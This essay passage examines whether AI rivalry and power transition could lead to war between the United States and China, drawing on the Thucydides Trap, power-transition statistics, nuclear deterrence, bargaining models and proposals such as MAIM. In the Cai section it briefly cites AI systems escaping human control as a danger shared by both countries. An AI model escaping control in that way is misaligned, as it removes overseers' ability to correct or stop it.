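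Yan attributes the forecast narrowing of the gap between China and the United States mostly to American politics, especially to allies concluding that no American policy will last more than four years. In this forecast, AI contributes little to the narrowing and is mainly what the two countries will compete over. By Yan's own scoring, 82.3% of an earlier set of Yan's predictions were correct.

### Cai Cuihong's "symbiotic competition"

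Cai's *Beyond the Thucydides Trap?* (2025) is the fullest Chinese treatment of the subject. Cai combines the claim about pace with the claim about the nature of power, and reaches a more hopeful conclusion than either suggests alone. Cai argues that AI has an "empowering" effect that worsens traditional rivalry and a "disruptive" effect that ties the rivals together.

AI's empowering effect is fairly familiar. AI helps armies find targets faster, and Cai reports that Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, raised the number found from about 30 an hour to 80. AI also raises productivity and helps governments spot economic and social problems early. China and the United States therefore compete over chips, talent, technical standards, and whose ideas about safe AI the rest of the world accepts.

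Cai gives four reasons why this strengthens the trap:

- AI improves quickly and a lead can feed on itself, so the balance of power may shift in years instead of decades.
- Neither government can see what the other's models can do. Inspectors could count missiles during the Cold War, but they cannot count a model's abilities, and each side may assume the worst.
- Washington fears that its lead is about to disappear, while Beijing fears that export controls will lock it into second place for good. Both then feel that they must act while they can.
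- Most AI has military as well as civilian uses, so even ordinary commercial progress can look like rearmament.

The disruptive effect works in the opposite direction. No country makes advanced AI hardware alone. American firms design the chips, a Dutch firm makes the essential lithography machines, factories in Taiwan and South Korea do most of the advanced manufacturing, and China refines rare earths and is a huge market. Breaking these links would hurt everyone. Cai also argues that some dangers, such as systems that escape human control, threaten both countries equally and so give them a reason to co-operate. Engineers in both countries use the same open-source code and the same tests, which gives each side a more realistic view of the other. Finally, no single state can dominate every layer of AI, from chips to applications, so there is no single dominant position to fight over.

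Cai calls the result "symbiotic competition". The rivals still compete hard, but both need the system they compete in, which limits how far either can go.

The argument about supply chains is the weakest part. Trade alone does not keep the peace, as Kugler and Tammen warned, and Cai acknowledges that Washington has used China's dependence on foreign chips against it. Cai also undermines the theory by urging China to develop its own chips and models so that it depends less on others. American policy has similar aims. If both governments succeed, much of the economic symbiosis will disappear.

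The argument about shared danger has better support, though the evidence is limited. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue, though it also describes this as a resumption. Experts continued to meet unofficially in the meantime. Sun hopes the two countries will come to see themselves as sharing a risk as well as competing, but says mistrust and the difficulty of checking promises make agreement on sensitive military matters unlikely for now.

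The open-source argument is stronger for Chinese models than for American ones. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, so Americans can examine them closely. The leading American companies keep theirs closed, and Beijing worries most about the American lead.

In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi Haotian (2025) of Peking University sorts international AI relations by how large the risk is and how easily governments can identify it. The four resulting patterns range from joint development to outright racing. Two countries can therefore work together on green industry while racing to build language models, which seems more realistic than a single label for the whole relationship. In an interview with Wu (2026) in *AI and New Geopolitics*, Cai said that the central question was what kind of system the competition is creating, as well as who leads in AI.

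### Xi Jinping and the trap

Xi has made the Thucydides Trap part of Chinese diplomacy. In Beijing in May 2026, he asked Trump whether the two countries could avoid drifting into war (de Guzman, 2026, *Xi Warns Trump of 'Thucydides' Trap'*). In Washington in September, Xi answered, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome." Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, thought this might be the most consequential sentence of the visit.

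In Shenzhen in November, Xi told Trump that relations were on a generally stable and positive course, according to Zhang's *Xi says China-U.S. relations generally stable, positive* (2026). At a summit with Trump and Vladimir Putin the same day, he called positive interaction between major countries "not optional, but a must", according to People's Daily Online's *Xi says positive interaction between major countries* (2026). The official phrase for the desired relationship is now "constructive strategic stability". In *Beyond the trap*, Warwick Powell, a commentator sympathetic to Beijing, presents it as a way out of Allison's Thucydides Trap.

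Writers at the Heritage Foundation and the Hudson Institute, two conservative think tanks in Washington, object that talk of the trap serves Beijing. The objection has some merit. Because Allison puts so much weight on the ruling power's fear, a Chinese leader who warns of the trap is also suggesting that Washington should be less afraid and resist less. The phrase also assumes China's rise. But the idea could still be correct even if it is convenient for Beijing, and Allison, who popularised it, is an American who wrote largely for American readers.

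Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, raises a different objection in *「修昔底德陷阱」的陷阱* ("The Trap of the Thucydides Trap"), arguing that the pattern in Allison's cases has more to do with types of government than with shifts in power. Huang counts 13 wars in the 16 cases, one more than Allison. All 13 wars involved at least one autocracy. In two of the three peaceful cases, both powers were democracies. The third was Portugal and Spain, where the Pope arbitrated. Two pairs of democracies are too few to establish a rule, and an AI system labeled the governments, though Huang checked the labels for consistency. Even if Huang is right, the argument gives little reason to expect peace between the United States and China, because China is not a democracy.

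## Whether parity leads to war, and whether AI raises the risk

The speed of a power transition matters for peace only if parity makes war more likely. The historical evidence for this is suggestive but limited, because few great powers have overtaken another and the wars that theorists study all happened before both sides could have nuclear weapons.

### The War Ledger and later tests

The main test is in *The War Ledger*, where Organski and Kugler (1980) compared power transition theory with two rival theories, balance of power and collective security. Collective security is the idea that peace lasts when every other country is ready to join forces against an aggressor.

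Organski and Kugler measured power by gross national product, which is similar to GDP, and divided the years from 1860 to 1975 into periods of about two decades. For each pair of leading powers, or "contenders", they asked whether the two were roughly equal, whether one overtook the other, and whether they fought each other in a major war. They counted only four wars as major: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars.

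| Power of the two contenders | No major war | Major war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtakes the other | 5 | 5 |

Half of the overtakings came with a major war, and no pair fought one without an overtaking. If the 20 observations were independent, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But the five warring pairs fought in at most four wars, so some pairs were in the same war and the observations are not independent. The test also leaves out satisfaction. Contenders that were equal but did not change places never fought, so parity alone was not enough for war in this sample.

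Later tests disagree about whether overtaking itself makes war more likely. Houweling and Siccama (1988) extended the analysis to all the great powers and still found a link between overtaking and war. This makes the statistical pattern look stronger, but it fits Organski's explanation less well, since most of those pairs were not fighting over who led the international order. Woosang Kim (1991) added allies' strength to each side and measured satisfaction by how closely a challenger's alliances resembled those of the dominant power. He found that equal power and dissatisfaction made war more likely, while overtaking made little difference. But countries also choose allies according to whom they expect to fight, so dissimilar alliances may be a sign of a coming war more than a cause of it.

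Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino (2009) complained that power transition theorists had been reluctant to examine their cases for evidence that leaders went to war for the reasons the theory proposes. The criticism is fair, because data showing that Germany was overtaking Britain before 1914 don't establish that anyone in Berlin or London decided to fight because of it. Only cabinet papers and diaries can provide that evidence.

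### What Allison's cases can show

Allison's list of cases is longer than Organski and Kugler's, but its criteria are looser. His team searched the past five centuries for rising powers that threatened to displace ruling ones, and relied on historians' accounts to decide which powers were rising and which were ruling. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. The four cases without a war are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Britain and France facing Germany since 1990.

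Several of the wars fit the pattern badly. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 even though the American economy was several times larger and Japan had no prospect of overtaking it soon. The Crimean War pitted Britain and France against a supposedly rising Russia that was falling behind them industrially. Allison treats the First World War as a contest between Britain and a rising Germany, but German leaders in 1914 also feared Russia's growing strength. On that reading, Germany was the declining power and fought to stop Russia's rise.

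The summary of *Destined for War* on ChinaFile (2017), an online magazine about China, sets Allison's count of 12 wars in 16 cases beside a warning that the two countries "are headed toward a war neither wants". It is tempting to conclude that the chance of war is 75%. There are several reasons not to:

- Allison did not draw the cases at random. Historians write more about rivalries that ended in war than about ones that fizzled out, so a search of their work probably turns up too many wars. If it missed eight peaceful rivalries, the share falls to 50%.
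- The cases overlap. Germany alone appears in four of them.
- Sixteen is a small number. Even a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%.
- Each case covers a long time. Over fifty years, a 75% chance of war works out at less than 3% a year.

Xinru Ma and David Kang raise a broader objection in *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024). Nearly all the cases in this literature are European and date from after the 1820s, and the leading journals they reviewed had no study of an East Asian case from before the late nineteenth century. Ma and Kang think this has led scholars to expect war from power transitions too often. In their account of East Asian history, China's neighbours mostly accepted its leading position for centuries, and its dynasties faced greater threats at home than from rising rivals. The main exception was in 1592, when Japan, a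 much weaker country than China, invaded Korea.

This is a good reason to doubt that the European pattern is universal. It is weaker evidence against Organski, because his theory predicts a long peace under one dominant and widely accepted power. East Asia had few real power transitions before the nineteenth century, so its history is more useful for studying satisfaction than parity.

### The nuclear objection

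All of Allison's wars had started by 1941, before anyone had a nuclear weapon. Gao Zhikai, a professor at Soochow University and vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, made this objection in a November 2026 interview on the Chinese news site ifeng. He thinks that conclusions from conventional wars cannot apply to two nuclear powers, because the United States could not defeat China without suffering grave harm itself. He also blames Allison for spreading the belief in Washington that war is coming, which easily leads people to think it is better to fight early than late.

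Organski and Kugler took nearly the opposite view. They concluded that nuclear arsenals make less difference than usually assumed, and that states in nuclear confrontations had not behaved as deterrence theory predicts. Events since then fit Gao's position better, since the United States and the Soviet Union, the only pair of nuclear rivals on Allison's list, never fought each other directly.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker.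 North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

This is a serious problem for a theory that measures power mainly by total output. If the United States cannot safely conquer China when China's GDP is 65% of its own, it cannot do so at 80% or 120% either, and China cannot safely conquer the United States at any of those ratios. Passing parity in GDP then changes much less than it did in 1914.

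Nuclear deterrence does not make conflict impossible. Fearon expects the risk of nuclear war to rise as the two sides care more about what is at stake, and gives Taiwan as an example. Nuclear powers have also fought each other on a smaller scale. In May 2025, a conflict between India and Pakistan lasted only days but quickly escalated to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Gao's argument is therefore convincing for a war of conquest, but much less so for a crisis over Taiwan that escalates out of control.

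### Why a declining state might attack first

War damages both sides, so two governments should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of a state with an 80% chance of winning. If the weaker side hands over about 80% of what is in dispute, both avoid the damage of a war.

Fearon's 1995 paper "Rationalist Explanations for War" gives two main reasons why governments fail to reach deals that would avoid war. Governments have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it, so they may disagree about who would win. They also face commitment problems, because no court can make a country keep its promises once it is strong enough to break them. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 that commitment problems cause many wars, including those that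 follow large, rapid shifts in power.

A small example shows how this can lead to preventive war. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of three periods. A war would settle who gets the prize in every remaining period, and would reduce the declining state's payoff by 0.1 in each. The declining state's chance of winning is 0.7 now but will fall to 0.3.

If the declining state fights at once, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a period, or 1.8 in total. The rising state can try to buy it off by giving up the whole prize today, which is worth 1. It can also promise to be generous later, but by then it will have no reason to give more than is needed to prevent a war. How much that is depends on how quickly power shifts:

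| | Chance of winning in each period | What a later war would be worth | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | War, because 1.8 is more than 1.4 |
| Two steps | 0.7, 0.55, 0.3 | 2 × (0.55 − 0.1) = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | A bargain exists, because 1.9 is more than 1.8 |

The declining state ends up equally weak in both cases, but when the fall is gradual, it is still strong enough in the second period to insist on a decent share, so it can wait. The size of the fall matters as well as its speed, since with these numbers a one-step fall to anything above 0.5 would also allow a bargain.

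A state that expects to drop from overwhelming superiority to a modest lead may have a reason to attack, even though its rival would not have reached parity. A state that has been sliding slowly towards equality for decades may not.

The losses from war also matter. If war reduced the declining state's payoff by 0.4 a period, fighting at once would be worth only 0.9, and the state would do better to accept the whole prize for one period and risk getting nothing afterwards. Nuclear weapons raise the losses far beyond that, which is the logic behind Gao's objection. But a cyberattack or an act of sabotage could slow a rival down and may do the attacker very little harm.

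### Could AI produce a sudden shift?

Ordinary economic growth is too slow to produce a one-step fall. At market exchange rates, China is probably years away from 80% of American GDP, and Ding expects general-purpose technologies to take decades to raise productivity. The writers who worry about preventive war over AI are mostly thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, and the much more capable "superintelligence" that might follow it.

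*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI systems could help to build better AI systems, which would help to build better ones still. If this "intelligence explosion" happened quickly, power might shift in one large step, giving one country a decisive advantage before its rivals could adjust.

The most systematic study of whether a state would go to war over advanced AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash. According to the newsletter Import AI, which quotes a later version, they consider what kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive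 military advantages and a lasting reward for being first. Burdette and Demelash still think such a war is unlikely. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they judge that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

China has more reason than the United States to fear a sudden loss of power if AGI arrives soon, because the United States has far more computing capacity. This reverses Allison's story, in which the ruling power, today the United States, is the fearful one. A premise in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Michael Beckley (2023) argues that rising powers have tended to become aggressive when they realised they would not catch up. If he is right, a China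 shut out of advanced AI would be more dangerous than one that was steadily gaining.

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, is less sure that Beijing would see it this way. China's leaders might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. The best downloadable Chinese model is only about three months behind the leading American models, which makes following closely look much more attractive than starting a war.

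The roles would reverse if the United States got AGI first and China was about to match it. Washington would then be protecting a monopoly, the situation that worries Burdette and Demelash more, and might have better weapons for doing so.

**Would a lead bring a sudden military advantage?** Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. One reader, who had looked into the question earlier that year, replied that the chance was below 10%. Both numbers are personal judgements, but Fearon gives detailed reasons for favouring the lower one.

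To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt, because nobody can rehearse the whole operation. The defender could also add decoys. Perfect missile defence would be no easier, because a country that feared it could send nuclear weapons by another route, such as an undersea drone, or smuggle them into the other country in advance. AGI might help design much better weapons, but factories would still have to make them and armies would have to learn to use them.

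Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly concludes that decisive victories between great powers would remain extremely difficult. This seems right to the extent that the attacker needs nearly everything to work, while the defender needs only a few surviving warheads. AI could make a bigger difference in a limited war. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, though they could reduce the danger by spreading out and moving around.

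Leaders act on what they believe. Mueller argues that their expectations about AGI matter more for stability than what it can actually do. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to use force in a crisis.

Governments can only partly observe a rival's progress in AI. Satellites can spot a data centre, but Delaney points out that they cannot show which algorithms are running inside it, especially if companies keep their best models to themselves. Spies could fill in some of the gaps. The effect on the risk of war is hard to predict. Secrecy may feed the fears that Cai describes, but it also leaves a government with little idea when to attack. Better information could calm those fears or confirm them.

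Two contributors to the RAND collection disagree about whether a faster AI race would be safer. Sarah Kreps considers the long, uncertain period before AGI the most dangerous, and thinks a faster, more open race could bring stability by giving everyone the same expectations. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because rivals in a hurry neglect safety and security. The bargaining example supports Brundage's preference for a slower pace. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, which two governments racing for a military advantage are unlikely to offer.

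### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some writers want to make the threat of preventive attack a source of stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, escalate to missile strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter countries from making such a bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position.

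Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and one of them developed the criticism in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat to attack is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, and intelligence is not good enough to show when a rival has reached it. A country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then protect itself. The threat would also commit both sides to starting a war on ambiguous evidence.

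The objection about thresholds is especially damaging because, under MAIM, a state would have to respond to a training run that may look like any other, whereas a nuclear attack is hard to miss. The objection about targets has less force against small-scale sabotage, which needs no missiles. Mueller accepts that covert attacks would be hard to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish, but attacks small enough to hide may also achieve little.

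Data centres have already become targets in war. Iran was already in conflict with the United States when it bombed Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and it was not trying to stop anyone from developing AGI.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests making AI systems and the rest of the country resilient enough to withstand an attack, an approach inspired by the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Resilience does not depend on anyone's ability to spot the decisive moment, but it is expensive, and Mueller warns that an attacker can look for whichever weak point remains.

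### Overconfidence

AI could also lead to war without shifting the balance of power. Joshua Rovner made this argument in *Foreign Affairs* in April 2026, and Observatorio Global UDLAP's *The Real Thucydides Trap* summarises it. In Rovner's account, Athens and Sparta had reached a stable balance before their war, with Athens supreme at sea and Sparta on land. They fought because each imagined it could win quickly without taking on the other's main strength.

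Rovner sees a similar illusion today. China hopes that AI-coordinated "saturation attacks" could paralyse American communications, while the Pentagon plans "blinding strikes" to force a quick surrender. If both were wrong, they would end up in a long, ruinous war. This is a modern form of Fearon's private information problem, because each side knows about its own new weapons and underestimates the other's. Such a war could start without parity or AGI, and nuclear weapons do not rule it out, because each side would expect the war to end before it went nuclear.

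Fearon points out an effect that could work the other way. If each side suspects that the other has hacked its systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will go to plan, and both may hesitate to start one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what generals tell their political leaders. Rovner therefore recommends regular contact between lower-ranking officers, emergency hotlines between leaders, and less public boasting about technology. Gao recommends something closer to the opposite, expecting peace only if Washington becomes convinced that China's army is unbeatable.
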